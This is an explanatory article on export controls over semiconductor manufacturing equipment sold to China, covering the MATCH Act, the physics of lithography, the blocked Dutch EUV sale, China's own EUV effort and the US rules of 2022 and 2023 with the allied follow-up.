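# US export controls on chipmaking tools and the MATCH Act

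## How chipmaking tools limit the supply of AI computing power

Export controls on chipmaking tools restrict the sale of the machines that make computer chips, which US law calls semiconductor manufacturing equipment. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies build nearly all of the advanced machines, apply these controls mainly to China. Chip factories, known as fabs, need the machines to produce the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), so a country that cannot buy the machines struggles to build its own AI computing power.

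In 2019, at US urging, the Dutch government stopped ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, from selling its most advanced type of machine to China. The United States adopted far broader rules in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands later added narrower ones. The gap between the US and allied rules led in 2026 to a bill called the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The bill would press allied governments to match US rules and, if they did not, would have the United States impose its own rules on their companies' exports.

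*Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), a statement to Congress, estimated that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips of the 90-nanometre generation, which first went on sale in 2004. Chris McGuire worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department and favours stricter ones. Chipmakers name each generation, or node, by a length in nanometres (nm), millionths of a millimetre. Smaller numbers mean newer chips, though the number no longer matches the size of anything on the chip. High-end AI processors belong to the 7-nm generation or later ones. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval of the MATCH Act on 22 April 2026 in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Its chairman, Brian Mast, argued that without foreign chipmaking tools China cannot make its own chips and probably will not be able to for years. His claim is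 too strong for chips in general but much closer to accurate for high-end AI processors.

### Computing power as a lever over AI

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling the hardware that supplies its computing power, or "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), an early and thorough account of the idea, describes data, algorithms and compute as AI's three technical inputs. Once data and algorithms are published, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The US government ran into this problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Access to compute is easier to restrict because chips are physical objects. Whoever holds a chip can cut others off, and nobody else can use the capacity that one user's calculation takes up.

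Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make compute governable. Large AI projects are easy to detect, because they need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw tens of megawatts. The owner of the chips can stop others from using them. Chips can be counted and their speed and memory compared, whereas researchers' talent can't be measured this way. Very few companies can supply the chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC held about 90 per cent of the contract market for chips at 10 nm and below, Samsung held the rest, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only ASML makes.

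Chipmaking tools matter to AI mainly because AI needs large amounts of compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to develop notable AI systems doubled about every six months after 2010, and grew 350 million-fold in 13 years. Over the same period, AI chip performance per dollar took two years or more to double. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips and linking them in larger clusters. Running the finished systems for millions of users takes still more chips. How much AI a country can develop and use therefore depends heavily on how many chips it can get, and the world's supply of chips depends on how many the fabs can make.

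The same paper cites export controls as proof that governments already practise compute governance, but expressly declines to call the controls wise or effective. Better algorithms can get the same performance from less compute, and some specialised models may be dangerous even though they need little of it. Restrictions also tempt the restricted country to smuggle hardware or build its own supply chain, and they concentrate power in the countries and companies that have the chips. A shortage of compute can therefore make a country's AI effort smaller and slower without guaranteeing that any particular system stays out of reach.

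### Why a government might control tools as well as chips

A ban on selling AI chips to a country works only while that country cannot make equivalent chips itself. McGuire argues for tool controls on this basis, reasoning that if China can buy chipmaking tools, it will eventually not need to buy the chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* argues that Washington set out to deny China advanced AI hardware but left gaps around "the machines that make the machines".

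Tools are also easier to track than chips. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), ASML shipped 374 deep-ultraviolet lithography machines worldwide in 2024, and only 129 were the immersion type that can make advanced chips. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, reportedly shipped 800,000 AI processors in 2025. Chips are also small enough to fit in a suitcase, while McGuire says that transporting one of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines takes three Boeing 747s.

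Unlike a smuggled chip, which adds only itself to a country's stock, a chipmaking tool adds chips year after year. Most of the immersion lithography machines that Chinese buyers acquired in 2024 can expose 275 to 330 wafers (the silicon disks on which fabs make chips) an hour. At the lower speed, a machine that never stopped would make about 2.4 million exposures a year (275 × 24 × 365). A 7-nm logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, so a single machine that did all of them could finish at most about 30,000 wafers a year, each carrying many chips. This estimate gives only an order of magnitude, because fabs stop machines for repairs, spread the steps over several kinds of machine and expose some layers more than once.

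Unlike chips, which need little from their makers after delivery, lithography machines need specialist maintenance about every six months, the American Enterprise Institute reports. In China, ASML's own engineers often do this work on site. The supplier's government therefore keeps some control over a machine long after the sale.

A country also cannot easily replace the tools. ASML spent 17 years and €6 billion on research before it could sell extreme-ultraviolet machines at scale, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). ASML's chief executive, whom McGuire cites, expected China to need 10 to 15 years to match the company's best machines.

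One drawback of restricting chipmaking tools is that the restrictions take effect slowly. Installed machines keep running after a ban on new ones, so the effect appears only as fabs fail to expand or old equipment wears out. Buyers who see a ban coming can also stock up. The American Enterprise Institute counts about two years between the first broad US rules and the fuller Dutch controls of September 2024, and Chinese chipmakers used that time to buy much of the equipment that the later rules covered. IAPS expects China's output of AI chips in 2026 to equal only 1 to 2 per cent of what US companies produce, and credits the controls. But the figure doesn't show how much of the gap the controls caused, since Chinese fabs trailed the leaders before the United States restricted anything.

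The same tools also make chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers, and nobody can tell from a tool where its chips will be used. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns that China's two main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, rely heavily on ASML equipment. A sudden end to deliveries or maintenance would cut their output and raise the price of consumer devices and servers. Memory prices had already risen about 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. The toolmakers would also lose sales, since China accounted for 27 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025.

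Critics add that controls push China to develop its own tools sooner. The standard reply, given in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, is that independence from foreign equipment was official Chinese policy before April 2018, when US restrictions on chip sales to the telecommunications firm ZTE opened the current round of controls. This shows that the controls did not create the goal, but not whether they sped up China's pursuit of it. *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, by the research firm TechInsights, found that Chinese toolmakers won business as foreign suppliers reduced their presence in China after the US-led restrictions, so the controls did bring them customers. They started from a low base, with 14 per cent of their home market and 3.2 per cent of the world market in 2023, by McGuire's figures.

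Tool controls limit only the chips a country can make for itself. A Chinese AI company can still import foreign chips or rent time on them abroad if separate rules on AI chips allow it.

### How a fab makes a chip, and who sells the machines

A wafer is a thin disk of silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. A fab turns it into advanced chips through hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines. IAPS estimates that the machines make up 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of a new fab, which is $10–20 billion. Single tools range from $5–10 million to nearly $400 million. Most of the work is a cycle of deposition, lithography, etching and measurement that the fab repeats for layer after layer of the chip. The tools for this cycle make up the core of fabs' equipment spending, according to Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026*.

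The cycle begins with deposition, in which a machine lays a thin film of insulator, metal or other material over the wafer. The most advanced machines add the film one layer of atoms at a time. The main suppliers are Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan. *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025* (Castellano, 2026) describes deposition as the largest and most diversified part of the equipment market.

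The next step, lithography, draws the circuit. The fab coats the film with a light-sensitive layer called resist. The lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the resist from a mask, a plate that works like a photographic negative. The light chemically changes the resist it hits, and a developing fluid washes away part of the resist, leaving a stencil.

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines do this with light that passes through lenses. The best of them, called immersion DUV machines, use light with a wavelength of 193 nm and sharpen the image by holding a film of purified water between the last lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, which they produce by vaporising 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second with a laser. Almost every material absorbs this light, including lenses, so the machines steer it with mirrors in a vacuum.

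ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. It also accounts for 90 per cent of immersion DUV shipments, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Nikon of Japan is the other established seller of immersion machines. Canon, also Japanese, makes simpler lithography equipment.

The next step is etching, in which a plasma, an electrically charged gas, eats away the film wherever the resist no longer protects it. The hard part is stopping at the right depth across billions of features at once. Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials also lead the market for etching machines. After etching, the fab strips off the remaining resist, cleans the wafer and, for some layers, fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity.

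Throughout the process, metrology tools check the width, thickness and alignment of what the fab has just built, and inspection tools, some using electron beams or X-rays, search for defects. An undetected fault in an early layer wastes all the later work on that chip. KLA, an American company, dominates the field, according to Castellano. After the last layer, the fab tests the wafer, cuts it into individual chips, or dies, and sends them for packaging.

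TechInsights valued the market for chipmaking equipment at $136.2 billion in 2025. ASML had the largest share at $27.5 billion, about a fifth, followed by Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. The total includes equipment for testing finished chips, so ASML's share of the market for tools used on wafers in the fab is higher. Castellano found that in 2025 ASML, Lam Research and KLA gained share in the markets they serve, while Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron lost share in theirs.

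Together the five hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market, according to McGuire, who cites *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 report from an inquiry by the House Select Committee on the CCP into tool sales to China. *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), puts the share of all American, Dutch and Japanese firms at over 90 per cent. These totals understate how much chipmakers depend on the suppliers, because a fab cannot replace a missing lithography machine with an extra etching machine. It needs every kind of tool in the cycle, and some kinds have only one or two sellers.

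### The limit that wavelength sets

Governments single out lithography because physics fixes how fine a pattern each type of machine can print. Engineers measure fineness by half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next in a pattern of evenly spaced lines. The smallest half-pitch that a machine can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

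The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer. A wider cone gives a sharper image. The numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, but immersion machines reach 1.35 by putting water, which bends light more than air does, between the lens and the wafer. The factor k1 covers everything else that affects resolution, such as mask design, illumination angle and resist quality. Engineers have spent decades lowering k1, but it cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure.

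At that floor, immersion DUV reaches about 36 nm (0.25 × 193 / 1.35), and a standard EUV machine, with a numerical aperture of 0.33, reaches about 10 nm (0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33). EUV's wavelength is 14 times shorter, but its patterns are only about three and a half times finer because its mirrors gather a much narrower cone of light than the lenses and water in immersion DUV. In production, fabs work somewhat above both limits.

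The 36-nm limit applies to a single exposure. A fab can print finer patterns with an immersion machine by building up a layer from several exposures, a technique called multiple patterning, but this takes more machine time and causes more defects. A rule that blocks only EUV machines therefore does not set a firm limit on how finely a country can pattern its chips.

### The vocabulary of export control

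The Export Administration Regulations contain the US rules on chipmaking tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. A licence is BIS's permission for a particular export. BIS's *Part 734*, the chapter on the scope of the regulations, distinguishes whether the regulations cover an item from whether exporting it to a particular buyer, in a particular country and for a particular use, requires a licence. Many goods covered by the regulations can be exported without one.

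An export that requires a licence can still go ahead if BIS approves it. BIS usually refuses applications under a policy of denial, but may approve many under a more permissive policy. In 2020, BIS imposed a licence requirement on exports to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, but applied a permissive policy. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that BIS then granted licences for chipmaking tools.

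A countrywide control requires a licence for an item regardless of who in the country is buying it. The US applies this kind of control to China for EUV machines and certain other advanced tools. A facility-based control depends on which fab will use the tool or what that fab makes. It can allow trade with plants that make older chips for civilian products, but it requires the exporter and BIS to know what happens inside a Chinese fab. BIS can inspect there only with the permission of Chinese authorities, and according to IAPS, Huawei has used networks of affiliated companies to get around limits on buyers. It can also be unclear what counts as one fab. If there is a warning sign that two buildings operate together, BIS treats them as a single facility unless it resolves the question in an advisory opinion.

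McGuire concludes from such problems that only countrywide controls can close the gaps. But these controls would also hit far more civilian production, so the choice between the two types depends largely on how one weighs leakage against harm to ordinary trade.

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and people to whom exports need a licence. BIS began it in 1997 to keep goods away from programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and later widened the grounds to include national security and foreign policy. Each entry has its own terms, but BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, describe a presumption of denial as the most common treatment of licence applications. They also explain that a listing does not automatically extend to a company's separately incorporated subsidiaries, which is a well-known weakness. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to cover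 companies at least half owned by listed entities, then suspended it that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

The United States needs a legal basis for regulating a machine shipped from the Netherlands to China, and one such basis is the machine's American content. A foreign-made item falls under US rules if controlled US parts and software make up more than a certain share of its value, called the de minimis threshold. For China the threshold is normally 25 per cent, so a $100 million machine with $30 million of controlled American parts would come under US rules, while one with $20 million would not. BIS has removed the threshold for some chipmaking tools, and in the cases that rule covers, a single American chip inside the machine can be enough to bring it under US rules.

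Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims control of some items made abroad, even if they contain no American parts. The rule covers an item if its maker used specified US technology or software, or a plant or essential equipment derived from such technology. A Japanese toolmaker that uses American machines or software to build a tool may therefore need a BIS licence to ship it to China.

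Allied governments run their own export licensing systems. More than forty states, including Russia, coordinate their control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996. Adding an item to the shared list requires consensus, which Russia's membership makes hard to reach.

Several US rules apply only where a fab makes "advanced-node" chips. In August 2026, BIS's *Part 772*, the definitions chapter of the regulations, contained the thresholds for that category. A chip that meets any one test for its type counts as advanced.

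| Type of chip | What it does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Calculates; AI processors are logic chips | Non-planar transistors, or a node of 16/14 nm or less |
| NAND memory | Keeps data when the power is off | 128 layers or more |
| DRAM memory | Holds the data a processor is working on | Memory cell area under 0.0026 square micrometres, or density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

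Non-planar transistors stand up from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat in it. Because the definition includes this test, a fab cannot escape the rule just by giving its process a larger node number. The DRAM cell limit is the area of a square about 51 nm on a side, and under the density test a 16-gigabit die counts as advanced if it is smaller than 80 square millimetres. Through-silicon vias are vertical wires that run through a die so that memory makers can stack dies on top of each other. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an AI processor, depends on them.

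The logic threshold lies well behind the leading edge and covers many chips that have nothing to do with AI. BIS has kept adding rules around the category. One in force since 19 November 2026 covers the design and fabrication of advanced-node chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because of the logic threshold, an American toolmaker may be free to ship an older etching machine to an unlisted Chinese fab that makes 28-nm chips for cars, but need a licence to send the same machine to a fab with a 14-nm logic line.

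## The refusal to sell extreme ultraviolet machines to China

The refusal to sell EUV machines to China began with an order for one machine. Silicon UK's *US 'Pressured' Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale* cites a Nikkei Asian Review report that SMIC placed the order with ASML in April 2018, though ASML has never named the customer. The Dutch government granted an export licence for the machine, which cost about $150 million, but ASML never delivered it. ASML says it has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

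### How the licence lapsed

US officials began working against the sale in 2018, as Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* revealed in January 2020. They looked into blocking it under US law, and the Commerce Department audited the machine's American content. One of Reuters' sources said the content fell short of the 25 per cent de minimis threshold. US officials were left to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale. They held at least four rounds of talks with Dutch officials, and in June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to block it.

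The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, a senior US security official raised the sale with the Dutch delegation, and Rutte received an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology. The Dutch government normally considers a renewal within eight weeks of expiry, but it did not grant one in that time. ASML applied again and was still waiting in January 2020.

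The Dutch government let one licence expire and left the next application unanswered, without ever announcing a ban. It declined to discuss the case, and Reuters inferred the effect of US pressure from the order of events. The inference is reasonable, but the White House meeting took place after the licence had expired, so the meeting can explain only why the government did not grant a new licence.

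### Why the refusal held

The Dutch government needed no new law to block sales to China, because EUV machines were already on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to *ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension* (2020), Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told reporters in January 2020 that the company could sell the machines to countries in the arrangement but needed a Dutch licence to sell them to China, which was outside it.

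The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022) covers a lithography machine that prints wafers if its light source has a wavelength shorter than 193 nm or its calculated smallest printable feature is 45 nm or less. The list calculates feature size with the resolution formula given earlier, setting k1 at 0.35. An EUV machine meets both criteria, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and a calculated feature size of about 14 nm (0.35 × 13.5 / 0.33). The best immersion DUV machine meets neither, because its wavelength is exactly 193 nm and its calculated feature size is 50 nm (0.35 × 193 / 1.35). The Netherlands therefore had to write national rules when it later decided to license immersion machines.

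The list also includes specially designed components for EUV machines, the blank plates used to make EUV masks, resists for EUV light, and some of the software for designing the masks. It does not forbid any sale, because each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence, and the Dutch government had approved this sale a year earlier. The list gave the government a ready way to refuse the sale, which it probably did because of US pressure.

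ASML was the only company that sold EUV machines, so one government's decision was enough to stop China from buying them. When several countries make a tool, a government that refuses a licence may only hand the order to a foreign competitor, unless it persuades the other governments to refuse too.

ASML also lost very little. Wennink said the delay would have "zero impact" on the company's finances because ASML would ship the machine to another country. It sold 26 EUV machines in 2019 for €2.8 billion, took EUV orders worth €6.2 billion, and expected to ship 35 in 2020. China's ambassador to the Netherlands had warned that a refusal might have consequences, but ASML kept selling older machines to China and expected its sales there to rise. Demand for EUV machines has since grown without China. ASML delivered 44 in 2025 and expects to deliver about 65 in 2026 and more than 80 in 2027, according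 to *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026), a 凤凰网 report on an interview with ASML's current chief executive, Christophe Fouquet.

Finally, the refusal came before any EUV machine had reached a Chinese fab. No Chinese production line depended on EUV, so the decision did not interrupt any output, and nobody had to decide whether ASML's engineers should keep maintaining EUV machines in China. Chinese fabs also could not stock up, because the only licence covered a single machine that was never shipped.

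In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that the US government believed an EUV machine could be operating in China despite the block. The US government has published no evidence for the claim (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). ASML denied having shipped an EUV machine, or any part specially designed for one, to China. An internal ASML presentation listed 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 retired, none of them in China, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report*.

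ASML has an obvious interest in denying that a complete machine reached China, but the physical facts support its denial. A machine weighs about 180 tonnes, has to be shipped on several aircraft and needs constant servicing. It is much harder to rule out that individual parts reached China through other sellers, and there is some evidence that they did.

### What an EUV machine has to do

Suppliers explain the principle of EUV lithography on their websites, but the difficulty is making every part of a machine work at once, all day, in a fab.

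The light source has to hit each small, moving droplet of molten tin with two laser pulses. A generator shoots out 50,000 droplets a second, each about 30 micrometres across. They travel at 70 metres a second, 1.4 millimetres apart. According to ASML, a weak pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, and a much stronger pulse then vaporises it. The flattening gives the second pulse more surface to hit, according to IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. This creates a plasma at hundreds of thousands of degrees, in which tin atoms lose up to 13 electrons and radiate over a broad range of wavelengths, including 13.5 nm.

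A curved mirror collects this light, and further mirrors carry it to the mask, which must also be a mirror, and on to the wafer. The mirrors are coated with many alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, which reflect 13.5-nm light and little light of other wavelengths. Even so, each mirror reflects only 68 to 70 per cent of the light reaching it, according to *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026), so less than 3 per cent would remain after ten reflections (0.7 to the tenth power). A maker therefore needs a very powerful source and nearly perfect mirrors, because weakness in one makes the other harder to build.

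The machine must also keep a vacuum along the light's whole path while it moves wafers in and out and vaporises tin at one end of the chamber.

EUV light also creates a problem in the resist. An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a DUV photon (193 nm / 13.5 nm), so the same dose of energy contains far fewer photons. Chance differences in where they land therefore matter more and can leave the edge of a line rough or broken. A country that built its own EUV machine would still need a resist suited to this light.

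ASML developed the main components of the optical system with three German partners, the companies Zeiss and TRUMPF and the research institute Fraunhofer IOF, according to World of Photonics. Zeiss makes the mirrors, some of which take months to produce, and TRUMPF makes the laser. Anyone copying the machine has to reproduce the skills of these suppliers as well as ASML's.

### China's own programme

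China has nevertheless built a machine that produces EUV light. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) described a prototype that a team of former ASML engineers completed in early 2025, housed in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The account comes mainly from two anonymous people with knowledge of the project. They said that the government runs it in secret and that Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. Some recruits worked under false names.

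The prototype fills almost a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The team tried and failed to match ASML's dimensions, then built a much larger machine to get more power. By December 2025 it was generating EUV light and being tested, but had not made a working chip. The main weakness was the optics, because the team could not obtain mirrors like those from Zeiss. An institute in Changchun had found a way to feed the light into the prototype's optical system, which still needed a lot of refinement.

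The two people said the project salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. One of them and another source said it also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it knew of no such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. A team of about 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components from EUV and DUV machines. The refusal kept complete EUV machines out of China, but not parts or people who knew how the machines worked.

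The Chinese government wanted the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype, in 2001, to the first commercial chips made with its machines, in 2019. At that pace, a prototype finished in 2025 would lead to commercial chips in about 2043. China could move faster because it has former ASML staff, salvaged parts and the knowledge that the method works. Jeff Koch, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis who once worked at ASML, told Reuters that a Chinese machine was technically feasible and that the only question was when. He would consider it meaningful progress if the light source had enough power, ran reliably and did not cause too much contamination.

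News from 2026 suggests that the programme is still far from that point. In October, Huawei's Richard Yu acknowledged that China still relied on DUV machines while its researchers worked on EUV, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware* (2026). The same month, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts, of which less than half a watt would remain after reflecting off ten mirrors. The company said 90 per cent of the prototype's components were Chinese and that commercialising it would take three to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*.

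Jo (2026) reported in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that South Korean experts doubted China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, who specialises in EUV at Hanyang University, saw the announcements partly as an attempt to persuade the US and its allies that restrictions were pointless. Ahn had yet to hear of anyone using for mass production a home-made DUV machine that China had publicised a few years earlier.

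China remains weak in optics even for the older DUV technology. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the country's leading home-made DUV machine uses Zeiss lenses. In September, a senior Zeiss manager said China was about 15 years behind in the most modern chipmaking equipment (*EUV-Lithografie-Technologie*, 2026). In November, Fouquet still put China's advanced chip technology 10 to 15 years behind.

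These forecasts conflict less than they seem. The 2028 and 2030 dates are for working chips from a prototype, while the South Korean experts' forecast is for a machine fit for commercial production. A laboratory could make a few working chips years before a fab could run the same machine at a tolerable cost.

### Whether the refusal bought time or created a rival

The timing supports the view that the refusal delayed China by years. If the prototype makes its first working chips between 2028 and 2030, that will be nine to eleven years after ASML's licence lapsed. This count starts a little too early, because SMIC would have needed time to bring an imported machine into use, and it also ends too early, because mass production comes after the first working chips. Reuters' sources also said that export restrictions as a whole had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency and limited Huawei's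 output of advanced chips.

The opposite view is that the refusal gave China a reason to build its own machine. IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025) calls the blockade a catalyst for the Chinese programme. The dates fit this view, since Reuters traced the prototype to a government push for self-sufficiency that began about six years earlier, and in 2019 China started an aggressive campaign to recruit chip experts from abroad. Huawei's recruiters had approached ASML employees since at least 2020. Fouquet, too, conceded that excessive restrictions could lead Chinese companies to invest more in their own technology, though ASML has a stake in that argument because it profits from its remaining sales to China.

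But the US also put Huawei, which now coordinates the project, on the Entity List in 2019, giving the company its own reason to want Chinese suppliers. China was already spending tens of billions of dollars to catch up in chips, so the refusal did not create that ambition. At most, it forced China to make the EUV machines it had hoped to buy.

Spending and staffing records from the Chinese institutes would be the best evidence of whether the refusal started China's EUV programme. If EUV research was already growing fast before SMIC placed its order, the refusal did not start the programme. A jump after mid-2019 would suggest that it did, especially at institutes with no ties to Huawei, where the Entity List is a less likely cause. SMIC's purchasing plans would show how much China lost through the refusal, since one machine for research is a much smaller loss than a series of machines for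 mass production.

China's record with DUV machines makes it doubtful that EUV sales would have kept the country from trying to build its own EUV machines. Chinese fabs still buy large numbers of ASML's DUV machines, yet China has also supported its own makers, and Reuters reported in July 2026 that production of Chinese-made immersion DUV machines had begun. The comparison is imperfect because the Netherlands had by then restricted exports of the better immersion machines.

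Both views could be right. Even if the refusal made China start developing its own machines earlier, it still delayed China's access to EUV as long as those machines arrive later than imported ones would have. The refusal would backfire if China ended up with more EUV capacity than imports would have given it, or began supplying other countries that ASML cannot serve. Signs of that would be Chinese machines running in commercial fabs, with known output and yields, and a domestic supply of mirrors to build more of them.

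## The October 2022 US rules and the 2023 agreement with Japan and the Netherlands

Chinese fabs couldn't buy EUV machines, but they could still buy most of the other tools they needed. On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted much of that trade, in the same set of rules that cut off China's supply of advanced AI chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the rules by citing China's use of advanced chips in nuclear weapons design, military planning and surveillance. A new list of restricted tools took effect the same day, before the public could comment. Japan and the Netherlands followed with narrower controls in 2023, which gave Chinese chipmakers most of a year to buy tools from Japanese and Dutch companies.

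### What the US rules restricted

BIS listed 11 kinds of deposition machine and required a licence to send any of them to any buyer in China. The entries describe what a machine does to the wafer. One covers machines that fill openings narrower than 40 nm with tungsten or cobalt without leaving a gap, and another covers machines that deposit the metals that set the voltage at which a transistor switches on. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* describes all 11 as having no foreign substitute and being used only for advanced chips, though the second point was not quite right for tungsten. A commenter on the rule told BIS that fabs had used equipment matching one tungsten entry for more than two decades, on chips of 90 nm and older, and BIS rewrote the entry in 2023.

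A separate rule covered far more goods but fewer buyers. It required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knew that it would help to develop or make chips at a Chinese fab producing advanced-node chips. The thresholds for logic and NAND were the same as in 2026, but the DRAM threshold was then a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. Exporters who did not know whether a fab made advanced-node chips still needed a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology.

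CSIS gives the example of SMIC, which had begun mass production of 14-nm chips at some of its plants. Those plants could expect BIS to refuse them every American tool. SMIC's 28-nm plants could not get the 11 listed machines, but the new rules did not stop them from buying tools that work for both old and new chips, though SMIC already needed a licence for these because it was on the Entity List. BIS later explained that "facility" meant a building, so two fabs on one site could face different rules.

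This depends on the tools staying where the exporter sent them. One commenter warned that Chinese chipmakers sometimes resold whole production lines to companies that made military products. BIS replied in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that such transfers already needed its permission and that toolmakers usually had staff on site. The point about staff is weaker for advanced fabs, because the same rules were driving American staff out of them.

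The October 2022 rules also required a licence for any US item that would help a company in China develop or make chipmaking tools or their parts. BIS feared that Chinese-made tools would otherwise make its limits on fabs obsolete. But American and allied toolmakers bought some of their parts in China, so in 2023 BIS gave them until the end of 2025 to find other suppliers or obtain licences.

The last restriction covered "US persons", meaning American individuals and companies. From 12 October 2022 they needed a licence to ship, help to ship or service even wholly foreign goods for a Chinese fab making advanced-node chips. BIS based this on its power to stop Americans from supporting foreign programmes for weapons of mass destruction. It reasoned that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons and that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made the chips' final use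 hard to trace. The rule as worded could have applied to Americans working for Dutch or Japanese toolmakers, and in 2023 BIS added exclusions for US persons employed by companies based in closely allied countries.

BIS reviewed licence applications under a presumption of denial, but decided case by case for fabs in China owned by American or allied companies. It soon gave Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers one-year authorisations to keep supplying their plants there.

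### Why acting alone left a gap

American companies don't make advanced lithography machines, and the October 2022 list included none. The rule on advanced fabs covered a Dutch or Japanese machine only if it was under US jurisdiction, usually because its American content exceeded the de minimis threshold. Lam Research therefore needed a licence to sell an ordinary etching machine to SMIC's 14-nm plants, but Tokyo Electron could sell them one without a US licence, and ASML could supply them with immersion DUV machines.

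CSIS also warned that the controls could eventually create new foreign competitors for American toolmakers. China would probably have needed decades to replace the forbidden American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Companies in those countries had mostly stayed out of markets that American firms dominated, because catching up would cost billions. A Chinese market without American sellers might have made the investment worthwhile, and the new products could then have competed with American ones elsewhere. This was a forecast, and CSIS named no company that had started such a project. Companies commenting on the rule also feared that foreign toolmakers would design American parts out of their machines to escape US jurisdiction.

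The US government knew the risk of acting before its allies, and CSIS gives two reasons why it did so anyway. Chinese chipmakers were already buying tools as fast as they could, so waiting would have let them buy more. US officials also wanted to show that they would not ask allies to bear costs that American companies were not bearing.

### The understanding with The Hague and Tokyo

In late January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to join the US in restricting exports of chipmaking tools to China. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", since details remained open. None of the three governments published the terms, probably to lower the risk of Chinese retaliation. CSIS's sources confirmed that the allies would restrict exports of advanced lithography machines to China and stop their companies from supplying replacements for the American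 tools that China could no longer buy. A month earlier BIS had put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's leading lithography company, on the Entity List, which CSIS thinks probably helped persuade the allies.

Japan published its rules on 23 May 2023, and they took effect on 23 July. They require a licence for 23 types of equipment. The IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024) counts 11 for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. This range was broader than that of the US list at the time, which covered only deposition tools. The rules apply to every destination, but Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* notes a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan but not China.

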